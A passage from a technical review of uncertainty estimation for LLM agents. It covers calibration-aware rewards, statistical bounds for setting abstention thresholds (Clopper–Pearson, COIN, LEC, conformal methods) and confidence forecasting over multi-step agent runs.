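For any p between 0 and 1, this equals p only when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, the model should state 67% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 89% for one with an 80% chance. If β₂ is twice β₁, it should state 33% for the 50% answer. The stated confidence still rises with p, so unequal weights don't change the ranking of one agent's answers. But comparing two sources trained with different weights would mislead an agent, unless its developers reverse the formula or recalibrate.

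With equal weights, the new reward turns out to be a version of the old one. If both weights are β, it equals

(1 + β) · [c − (β/(1 + β)) · (q − c)²]

Multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which behavior earns the most, so with β = 0.5 the margin-separated reward is equivalent to subtracting one-third of the squared error, which the researchers tested as a separate method. That method also has a margin, since a right answer earns at least two-thirds and a wrong one at most 0. The small differences between the last two rows of the table must therefore come from different weights or from chance in training, not from the separation itself.

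Both versions improved all three models' ECE and AUROC on every dataset. With the margin-separated reward, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on SimpleQA Verified fell from 0.441 to 0.150 and its AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.837. For Qwen3-4B, ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.106 and AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.929. The ECE improvements don't show that training works better than ordinary recalibration, because the paper's only recalibrated baseline used a fixed temperature of 1.5 instead of one fitted to labelled answers. The AUROC improvements are better evidence, since fitting a temperature could not have produced them.

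The researchers also tested the trained agents with a commercial web-search service. They report that these agents were better calibrated than agents trained on correctness alone, with accuracy within one percentage point of theirs. Replacing the old copy of Wikipedia with live search raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-3B agent trained on correctness alone from 34.8% to 76.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and lowered its ECE from 0.610 to 0.213. An agent that is nearly always confident looks much better calibrated when its tool is usually right. A recalibration map fitted with one search tool would therefore not carry over to the other.

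The reward also improved the code agent's calibration. It lowered ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500 and from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024, though the AIME error is still far too high for the agent's confidence to be used as a probability. Xuan and colleagues trained the search and code agents separately, so they don't show whether one agent could learn to give confidence scores that are comparable across both tools.

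### Training the decision to call a tool

An agent's confidence in its next action can also become less informative during training. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that must answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information or say that it can't help. They measured its uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so low perplexity indicates high confidence.

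Before training, Qwen3-4B usually had a lower perplexity on its right decisions than on its wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right decisions raised the overlap to 70.2%. The agent decided correctly somewhat more often, but its confidence had become a worse guide to its mistakes. (The paper's introduction describes the same two percentages as the share of decisions that were wrong but confident, which is a different quantity.)

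Their method, TRUST, adds perplexity to the reward. For each situation, the agent samples several responses, and a margin m measures how much higher the perplexity of the wrong decisions is than that of the right ones. The reward is

reward = format score + answer score + σ(m/0.1) · decision score

Here σ is the S-shaped function from Platt scaling. The decision score is 3 for the right action, 2 for a related one and 1 otherwise. If wrong decisions have an average perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1, the multiplier is 0.88. It is 0.5 if the averages are equal and 0.12 if they are reversed.

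With this reward, the overlap was 35.3%, close to its level before training. Accuracy on When2Call, which tests these four decisions, rose from 69.4% before training to 72.5% with the multiplier fixed at 1 and to 80.8% with TRUST. TRUST also improved results on two broader tests of tool use. On one, ToolSandbox, it raised the score from 52.9 to 56.4, while training without the multiplier lowered it to 39.4.

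This reward multiplies the decision score by a factor that is larger when the model is already surer of right decisions than of wrong ones. All the responses sampled in one situation get the same multiplier, so no single response earns more for being less certain. Unlike the squared-error penalty, this reward doesn't make the true probability the best thing to report. Zhou and colleagues report how far the distributions overlap but not an ECE. A perplexity would still need recalibration before an agent could use it in Chow's rule.

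The training also changed the kind of mistake the agent makes. The rate of answering directly when a tool was needed fell from 24.8% in the run without the multiplier to 5.1% with TRUST, but the rate of calling a tool that the situation didn't support rose from 5.7% to 17.8%. Zhou and colleagues add the two rates together and report an improvement from 30.5% to 22.9%. That sum treats every mistake as equally bad, although an unnecessary search may cost a fraction of a cent and an unnecessary ticket purchase 22 euros. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separate calibration and separate thresholds for calling a tool and for answering directly, because mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences.

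## Setting the threshold for abstaining

Once the agent has chosen its best answer, it must decide whether that answer is good enough to give. Chow's rule puts the threshold at 1 − d, but only if the score is a true probability, which a developer can't assume. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and whose maker describes those probabilities as calibrated. On the task of finding unfair clauses in terms of service, a threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 score (which penalises both missed clauses and false alarms) of 0.50. Thresholds tuned on labelled examples raised it to 0.75.

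However, tuning alone doesn't guarantee the true error rate, because a threshold that gives a 5% error rate on a few hundred labelled questions may do so partly by luck. Developers can allow for this by calculating how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

### Bounding the error rate

The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the whole system, including its models, tools, prompts, recalibration maps and rule for choosing among sources.
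2. Run it on labelled questions that played no part in building it. For each question, keep the answer it chooses and that answer's score.
3. Sort these answers by score. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate above each threshold.
5. Use the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. If there is none, abstain on every question.

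The usual choice in step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would be just barely believable:

Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j answers out of n, and δ is the risk that the bound turns out too low, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If there are no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)^n = δ. To claim an error rate below 5%, a developer needs 0.95^n to be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 accepted answers without an error. One error raises the requirement to 93 answers, and two errors raise it to 124. A target of 1% requires 299 answers even if all of them are right.

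Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

b = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

It is valid but much looser. Without any errors, it needs 600 answers to support the claim that takes 59 with Clopper–Pearson.

These figures apply to one threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tried ten and the tests were independent, at least one bound would be too low up to 40% of the time. The tests actually overlap, because a lenient threshold accepts every answer a strict one does, but the risk is still above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with ten, each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence, and the developer needs 104 accepted answers without an error instead of 59.

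Suppose the museum agent's developers have 1,000 labelled questions and a target of 5%, and decide beforehand to test five thresholds. The correction sets δ to 0.01 for each threshold, so they need the 99% bound.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | 99% bound | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
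| 0.70 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60 | 800 | 48 | 6.0% | 8.2% | 7.6% |

The developers should choose 0.80, so the agent answers 40% of questions. At 0.95 it made no mistakes, but 80 answers are too few to show that the error rate is below 5% at this level of confidence. At 0.70 the observed error rate is well below 5%, but the upper confidence bound is above 5%.

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order is often more efficient. The developers start with the strictest threshold, use the full δ of 0.05 each time, and stop at the first one that fails. They can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, so no further correction is necessary. In the example, the thresholds down to 0.70 pass with 95% bounds, which raises coverage to 60%. But an early failure ends the search, so the first threshold has to accept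 enough answers to have a chance of passing.

### COIN and its predecessor

In 2017, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* applied the same exact bound to image classifiers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the labelled images by confidence and finds a threshold by binary search. With about 5,000 images, it tests only 13 thresholds and divides δ by 13. They set δ at 0.001, which is much stricter than 0.05. On CIFAR-10, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92% when the target error rate was 1%, and 96.0% with an error rate of 4.9% when the target was 5%.

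Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) bring the approach to language models in *COIN*. COIN takes any uncertainty score, counts errors among the labelled answers that each threshold would accept, computes a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding bound, and picks the most lenient threshold that meets the target. The researchers tested it with δ at 0.05 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions. They compared it with conformal alignment, an earlier method that checks every new answer against the whole calibration set (the labelled questions used to set a threshold).

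The comparison between COIN and conformal alignment used power, the share of a model's right answers that the system keeps. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a target error rate of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the right answers and conformal alignment kept 49%. On TriviaQA, COIN's lead reached 40 points at a target of 19%. These targets are loose. On CommonsenseQA, the error rate stopped rising at 16.5%, which suggests that at more lenient targets the model was answering every question and the threshold had no effect.

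COIN also worked with few labels, but was more conservative. On TriviaQA, with a target error rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.6% when half of the data went to calibration and 10.2% when only a tenth did. Fewer labels give a higher bound on the error rate, so the system accepts fewer answers.

On CommonsenseQA, COIN often had higher power with Hoeffding's bound than with Clopper–Pearson, by 13 points for one model, even though Hoeffding's bound is never the lower of the two and so can't accept more answers on the same data. This is probably because Wang, Duan and colleagues set power to zero in any trial whose test error exceeded the target. Thresholds set with Clopper–Pearson bring the error closer to the target, so chance variation in the test questions pushes it over more often. Clopper–Pearson is still the better choice for a developer who wants the most answers for a given guarantee.

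The argument for COIN's guarantee has a gap. Wang, Duan and colleagues make no Bonferroni correction because the error rate normally rises as the threshold becomes more lenient. Their formula picks the most lenient threshold for which all stricter ones also meet the target. But the strictest threshold accepts only one answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. Read literally, the formula therefore finds no acceptable threshold, and the agent never answers. Elsewhere they describe taking the most lenient threshold whose own bound meets the target. That version gives usable thresholds, but the proof doesn't cover it, because each unsafe threshold then has its own chance of passing by luck.

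In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the length of the list. Their printed algorithm instead scans every score in the calibration set and uses the undivided δ, so a programmer who copied it would lose the guarantee.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

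The bounds above limit the chance of choosing a bad threshold. A weaker kind of guarantee requires the error rate to meet the target only on average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. Some of those sets can therefore produce a threshold that is too lenient, as long as others make up for it.

*LEC* (2025) sets the threshold using a target error rate, α. Each accepted wrong answer adds 1 − α to a running total, and each accepted right answer subtracts α. The method chooses the most lenient threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With a target of 20%, this takes five right answers if none are wrong, or nine if one is wrong. Clopper–Pearson would require 14 right answers and no wrong ones at 95% confidence.

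Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found that this rule can miss its target. In a case they constructed with 25 calibration questions, the exact error rate is 20.8% instead of 20%. The excess is small, but it disproves the general claim. It arises because the total goes up and down as the threshold moves, so a search for the most lenient passing threshold favors those where the sample happened to look better than it should.

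The replacement method first certifies one safe threshold on separate labelled data, then relaxes it by a limited number of answers. This leaves many more questions unanswered than LEC does. On TriviaQA with a target error rate of 20%, Qwen2.5-32B answered 39.0% of questions under the new method with an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 63.8% and 20.2% under LEC. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% instead of 34.7%. Learn then Test, an older family of methods that tests thresholds much as described above, answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. It also gives the stronger kind of guarantee, so it seems the better default.

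Conformal prediction, which many papers on this subject build on, instead guarantees that the set of answers it returns contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. Developers score the right answers to a set of labelled questions and choose a threshold that about 95% of those scores reach. The system then returns every candidate answer whose score reaches the threshold. For the museum question, the set might be 18 and 22 euros, which an agent can't use if it needs a single price to buy a ticket.

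A related method, conformal abstention, limits the share of all questions that the agent answers wrongly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that this differs from the error rate among the agent's answers. If the agent answers 40% of questions and may be wrong on 5% of all questions, up to 12.5% of its answers can be wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The museum agent's developers can claim that they chose the threshold of 0.80 using a procedure with at most a 5% chance of picking a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%. That error rate is an average over the accepted answers to questions like those in the calibration set, not the chance that a particular answer is wrong. The procedure doesn't guarantee any particular level of coverage.

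An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers concern large museums, and 2% of those give a wrong price. The other 10% concern small museums, and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is still only 4.8%, which meets the 5% target. To claim an error rate of at most 5% for each of ten kinds of museum, with 95% confidence overall, the developers would need at least 104 accepted answers of each kind, or 1,040 in all, without an error. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats controlling risk within groups as a separate problem.

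Accepted answers can also still have misleading confidence scores. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, so it counts as a success for an ordinary selective classifier, but a doctor needs to know the risk. They train a selector to reject cases where the model's confidence is unreliable. In tests on images and lung scans that differed from the training data, the selector reduced calibration error on accepted cases by 18% to 25% compared with ordinary confidence thresholds.

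The guarantee also depends on accurate grading. For its open-ended questions, *COIN* by default counts an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.7. This could let a wrong answer pass, because "An adult ticket costs 18 euros" and "An adult ticket costs 22 euros" are very similar sentences. Accepting wrong answers makes the bound too low, while rejecting right ones only makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

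### Why the bound needs the selector's own answers

Even if each source has a threshold certified to meet an error target, an agent that chooses among the answers that pass can exceed that target. Suppose memory and web search each clear their thresholds on the same 1,000 questions, and each is wrong on 50 of them. Both meet a 5% target. If they never err on the same question and the wrong answer always has the higher score, an agent that follows the higher score is wrong on 100 questions, or 10%. Real scores are rarely this misleading, but certifying each source separately can't rule it out.

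Choosing among sources also changes which questions each one answers. If web search handles all the easy questions, memory answers only the hard ones, where it makes most of its mistakes, so its error rate over all questions no longer applies.

A bound computed on the chosen answers accounts for all these effects, as well as the inflated scores from picking the highest of several. *LEC* likewise concludes that a system that routes questions between two models must be calibrated on its joint results to control its error rate.

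The labelled questions must also be new to the system. If the developers used them to fit the recalibration maps or the joint model, the system will probably do better on them than on other questions. Trying many prompts on the same set and keeping the best one causes the same problem.

### When the system or the questions change

According to Dong and Shinnou, the bound assumes that the calibration questions and later questions come from the same distribution, and that the model and the way it generates text stay fixed.

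A change in the mix of questions is enough to violate the first condition. Suppose the accepted answers have an error rate of 2% on easy questions and 14% on hard ones. If there are four easy questions for each hard one, the overall error rate is 4.4%. If the two kinds become equally common, it rises to 8%, even though the agent hasn't changed. The deferral threshold in a cascade can have the same problem.

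An updated model or a new tool breaks the second condition because it changes the answers, the scores and the selector's choices. The old bound then no longer applies, even if the error rate falls. A new prompt can also break the condition. *I-CALM* (2026) set thresholds for GPT-5 mini with a corrected Clopper–Pearson bound on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the error rates on held-out questions all stayed below their targets. Prompts that described different rewards for answering and abstaining changed how coverage and errors varied with the threshold, so a threshold set for one prompt can't be assumed to suit another.

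Developers can watch for some of these changes without labels. If the museum agent answered 40% of the calibration questions and now answers 60%, either the questions or the scores have changed. Steady coverage is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because accuracy can fall while the scores stay the same, as happens with answers from memory when museums raise their prices. Only fresh labels can restore the guarantee. For one threshold fixed beforehand, 59 newly checked answers without an error would again support the claim that the error rate is at most 5%.

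### Scores that cannot meet a strict target

Sometimes no threshold is strict enough to meet a target error rate. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. They used three scores based on entropy or token probability: the average negative log-probability of the answer, semantic entropy, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy. For each target, they chose the most lenient threshold that met the target error rate on calibration questions, without a statistical bound on the true error rate.

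With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, none of the three scores could bring the error rate down to 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. The cause is the confident error described earlier, where a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of those were wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of the 400 are wrong. The strictest threshold still accepts all 400, with an error rate of 15%. More labels would give a more precise estimate of that error rate but couldn't lower it.

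Phillips and colleagues then added a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is right, and combined it with the entropy score using a small logistic regression. The probe gave different values to answers that all had zero entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

The two signals fail on different questions. The table gives their AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
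|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The combined scores gave lower error rates for Ministral on the biomedical questions and kept them much closer to strict targets. Adding the probe improved most combinations of score and dataset when results were averaged over the four models. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe didn't reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong.

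The study may overstate how far systems miss strict targets. If no threshold meets a target, a real system would abstain on everything and so give no wrong answers, but the study's measure counts the model's ordinary error rate. With a proper bound, a weak score should usually lead to very low coverage rather than too many errors. The study also covers only small models and short answers.

### Training the model to abstain

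Developers can instead try to train the model to say "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares this training with selecting among an unchanged model's answers. Both approaches used Qwen3-14B and the same scoring rule. For a requested threshold τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores zero. Under Chow's rule, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above τ. The main tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

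To train the abstainers, the researchers told the model the threshold and applied four variants of reinforcement learning. For selection, the unchanged model answered every question and a filter determined whether to show the answer. The simple filter was the recalibrated P(True) score described earlier. The learned selector was a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, and then recalibrated on 500 more questions.

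The table averages coverage and score over both thresholds. NQ-Open is a set of questions that people typed into Google. The researchers used it only for testing and did not refit anything to it.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Error rate | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
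| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors on them. Extra labels alone don't explain the gain, because refitting the P(True) score on the same 8,000 labels kept the answers in the same order and so hardly changed the result. Most of the extra coverage came at the threshold of 0.85, where the simple filter released 0.1% of answers (two of 2,000) and the selector released 20.9%.

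Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain far more often, but its best average score was below the simple filter's. Results varied a good deal between runs, and the differences between variants were too uncertain to show that any change in the training helped. Training also took longer, about 24 hours for twelve runs compared with two hours for three selectors. The method may be part of the problem, because it compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question. If none of the responses abstains, a higher penalty lowers every reward equally, so the comparison cancels it out. The experiment was small, with 504 training questions per run, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't work.

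On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining. A threshold of 0.65 should keep the error rate below 35%, but 45.7% of the selector's answers were wrong. At 0.85 the rate should have been below 15%, but it was 33.8%. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from probabilities that were accurate on TriviaQA but far too high on NQ-Open.

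Strict grading explains some of these errors. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a reference exactly, and a review of 150 responses, only part of the data, found 40 right answers among those marked wrong. With these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to show whether answering was better or worse than abstaining. The researchers didn't recalibrate the selector on labelled NQ-Open questions, so it is unclear how much of the loss a few hundred new labels would have recovered.

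## Uncertainty in tasks of many steps

Most of the scores so far rate one answer or one action, but some tasks take many steps. To buy a museum ticket, for example, an agent has to find the museum's site, read the price, choose a day, fill in a form and pay. The user cares whether the right ticket arrives, so the agent needs a score for the whole run, early enough to act if the run is going badly.

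### Why step scores don't multiply

Suppose a run has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, and succeeds only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, 95% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, which is possible because 20 × 5% = 100%, no run succeeds. The step accuracies are the same in all three cases, so they aren't enough to tell which case applies.

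*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows formally that calibrated scores for steps don't imply a calibrated score for the run. Step scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are right. A score for the run is calibrated if, at each step number separately, 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of eventual success do succeed. If one coin toss decides both steps of a two-step run, each step succeeds half the time, so a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated for steps, and the product of the two scores is 0.25. But half the runs succeed if both steps succeed on heads, and none do if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

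For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are right is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of the two steps. If the steps have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that both succeed is 72% when ρ is zero and 78% when ρ is 0.5.

Multiplication does work for any number of steps if each factor is the right one. Let q_k be the chance that step k is right given that all earlier steps were right. The product of the q_k is exactly the chance that the whole run is right. The difference between q_k and the ordinary accuracy p_k is

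q_k − p_k = ρ_k · √(p_k(1 − p_k)) · √((1 − R)/R)

R is the chance that all steps before k were right, and ρ_k is the correlation between step k being right and all the earlier ones being right. When ρ_k is positive, step k is more likely to be right if all the earlier steps were right than it is overall (p_k), and the difference grows as R falls. With p_k = 0.95 and ρ_k = 0.1, the difference is 0.7 percentage points when R is 90% and 2.9 points when R is 36%. A weak correlation therefore matters more late in a long run, when R is lower.

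Both formulas assume that one wrong step ruins the run, which isn't true of an agent that can repeat a failed search. The paper also considers a definition in which a step is right if the run can still succeed after it. This removes only part of the problem, although the paper says it removes all of it, because the product of calibrated step scores can still be wrong. If both steps succeed when a single coin toss lands heads, a constant score of 0.5 is calibrated under the new definition, but the product is 0.25 and the true chance of success is 0.5.

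The researchers measured the effect in ALFWorld, the household simulation also used to test ReDAct. An expert planner in the simulation gives the number of steps left to the goal, and they counted a step as right if it didn't increase that number. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 49% chance of no wrong step in the first 20, but the actual share of runs with no wrong step was 62%. Over 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

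Errors in the confidence scores can matter much more than correlation between steps. If an agent states 95% confidence at every step but is right 90% of the time, multiplying its scores over 20 steps gives a 36% chance of success, while the true chance is 12% if errors are independent. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 to 0.20 for the stated confidence in single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence shifted the product by 0.468 and correlation shifted it by 0.048.

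### Measuring calibration during a run

An alternative is to ask the agent at each step for the chance that the whole run will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes a metric for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). A checkpoint is a point where the agent makes a forecast. The metric pairs every forecast with the final outcome of its run and computes the ordinary ECE over all the pairs, so nobody has to label individual steps.

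Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success for each of 100 runs at step 1, and 70 of them eventually succeed. Fifty runs succeed before step 10. The other 50 reach step 10, where the agent again forecasts 60% for each, and only 20 succeed. Of the 150 pooled forecasts, 90 were for runs that succeeded, which is 60%, so the TC-ECE is zero. Yet the forecasts were 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10. The paper therefore recommends also reporting the signed gap, which is the average forecast minus the success rate, at each step.

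The experiments compare the agent's forecasts with those of a baseline, a logistic regression fitted to past runs with the step number as its only input.

| Model and task | Success rate | Agent's forecast: TC-ECE | AUROC | Step number only: TC-ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
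| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, where two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, the agent ranked runs better than the step-number baseline but was less well calibrated. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On ALFWorld, where runs could last 50 steps, the baseline was clearly better on both measures. In a fourth test, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the baseline did, but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was 0.248, twice that of the weaker Qwen model on the same questions.

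The baseline did well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue toward the limit, which makes a late step number a sign of likely failure. But at any given step, the baseline gives every run the same score, so a monitor can't use it to judge which of two runs at step 10 is more likely to fail. Its AUROC comes entirely from comparing forecasts made at different steps.

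The same pooling may explain Llama's AUROC of 0.293, far below chance. Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 over the first ten steps to above 0.8 over the last ten, while the share of runs that would eventually succeed fell. These opposite trends alone could push a pooled AUROC below 0.5. The paper concludes that a monitor that relies on these forecasts would do worse than one that ignores them, but this may not hold for a monitor that compares runs at the same step.

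In all four tests, the forecasts became more overconfident toward the end. For Qwen2.5-32B, the signed gap rose from −0.17 at the first step to +0.32 at the sixth. A single recalibration map for all steps lowered its TC-ECE to 0.028 but hardly changed the overconfidence in the late steps. Separate maps for early and late steps could correct this, but few of these runs reached the late steps, so developers would need many more runs to fit the late map.

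### Averaging over a whole run

Oh and colleagues tested three familiar scores on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They averaged each score over everything the agent wrote during a run and checked whether this average predicted the run's success. The last three columns give the AUROC.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Verbalized confidence |
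|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Many of these values are close to chance. The figures for Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks are based on very few failures, and none of its correlations with success was statistically significant.

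Averaging is probably part of the problem. If an agent is 95% confident in 19 steps and 30% confident in one, its average is still 92%, even if the doubtful step was the payment. The pilot's scores also cover only the agent's own output, whereas Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a run as a sum that includes uncertainty about what the customer and the tools will return.

A sum of the steps' uncertainty scores can only grow as a run gets longer, even when an added step makes an error less likely. For example, asking a customer which day they want adds a step but reduces the chance of a wrong booking. Oh and colleagues raise this as an open problem for existing ways of combining step scores.

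### Early confidence in research tasks

A warning that comes late in a failing run saves little computation. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early in a run uncertainty scores begin to predict failure. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered hard research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The models stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also computed four scores from token probabilities.

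Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the last step. Halfway through the run, no score averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all averaged below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone. A live monitor also can't locate the halfway point, because it depends on when the run ends.

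The researchers attribute the weak early scores to changes of direction, which they call path switching. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 65% to 70%, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, then for headmasters who met both conditions. Only the third search led to the answer. The early confidence scores applied to searches that the agent later dropped, so they were poor predictors of the final result.

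On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and a right answer stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch, but was 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence.

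The claim in the paper's subtitle that early uncertainty "cannot predict failure" is too strong outside research tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work in a command line, stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files and so commit the agent to a path, whereas an abandoned web search changes nothing. Agents did switch direction much less often on these tasks.

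Confidence was also poorly calibrated, even at the last step, where it ranked runs well. Average confidence was 77% halfway through, though only 31% of those runs succeeded. At the end, average confidence was 65%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34, so even the final confidence would need recalibration before use in Chow's rule.

### Agreement among repeated runs

An agent can also repeat the whole task and compare the runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. Ten runs on the same question produced 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions on average, depending on the model. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions with at most two different sequences and 41% to 65% on those with four or more. Mehta reports that this difference remained after controlling for difficulty. Measures of consistency detected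 failures with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78.

For selective prediction, Mehta had the agent answer only when three runs agreed. It then answered 54% to 62% of the questions and was right on 87% to 88% of those it answered, 6 to 14 points better than single runs. This method requires no labelled questions, but it can't be set to a chosen error rate, so a developer who needs 95% accuracy would have to require more agreement and check whether that is enough. Runs by the same model can also agree on a wrong answer, as single samples do.

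Either agreement between runs or stated confidence can be the better score, depending on the task. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and compared ten measures of consistency with final stated confidence on two of their models. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, and semantic entropy, a consistency measure computed by counting answers, had 0.84. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, stated confidence had 0.74 and semantic entropy had 0.82.

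These results conflict less than they seem to, because the scores use different information at different times.

| Score | What it uses | When it is available | Extra cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the run, customer service | the agent's own output at all steps | after the run | almost none | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Stated confidence halfway, web research | the search so far | during the run | one line per step | at most 0.60 on average |
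| Stated confidence at the last step, web research | the completed search and the answer | after the run | one line | 0.85 on average |
| Consistency among ten runs, HotpotQA | differences between runs | after all the runs | nine more runs | 0.62 to 0.78 |

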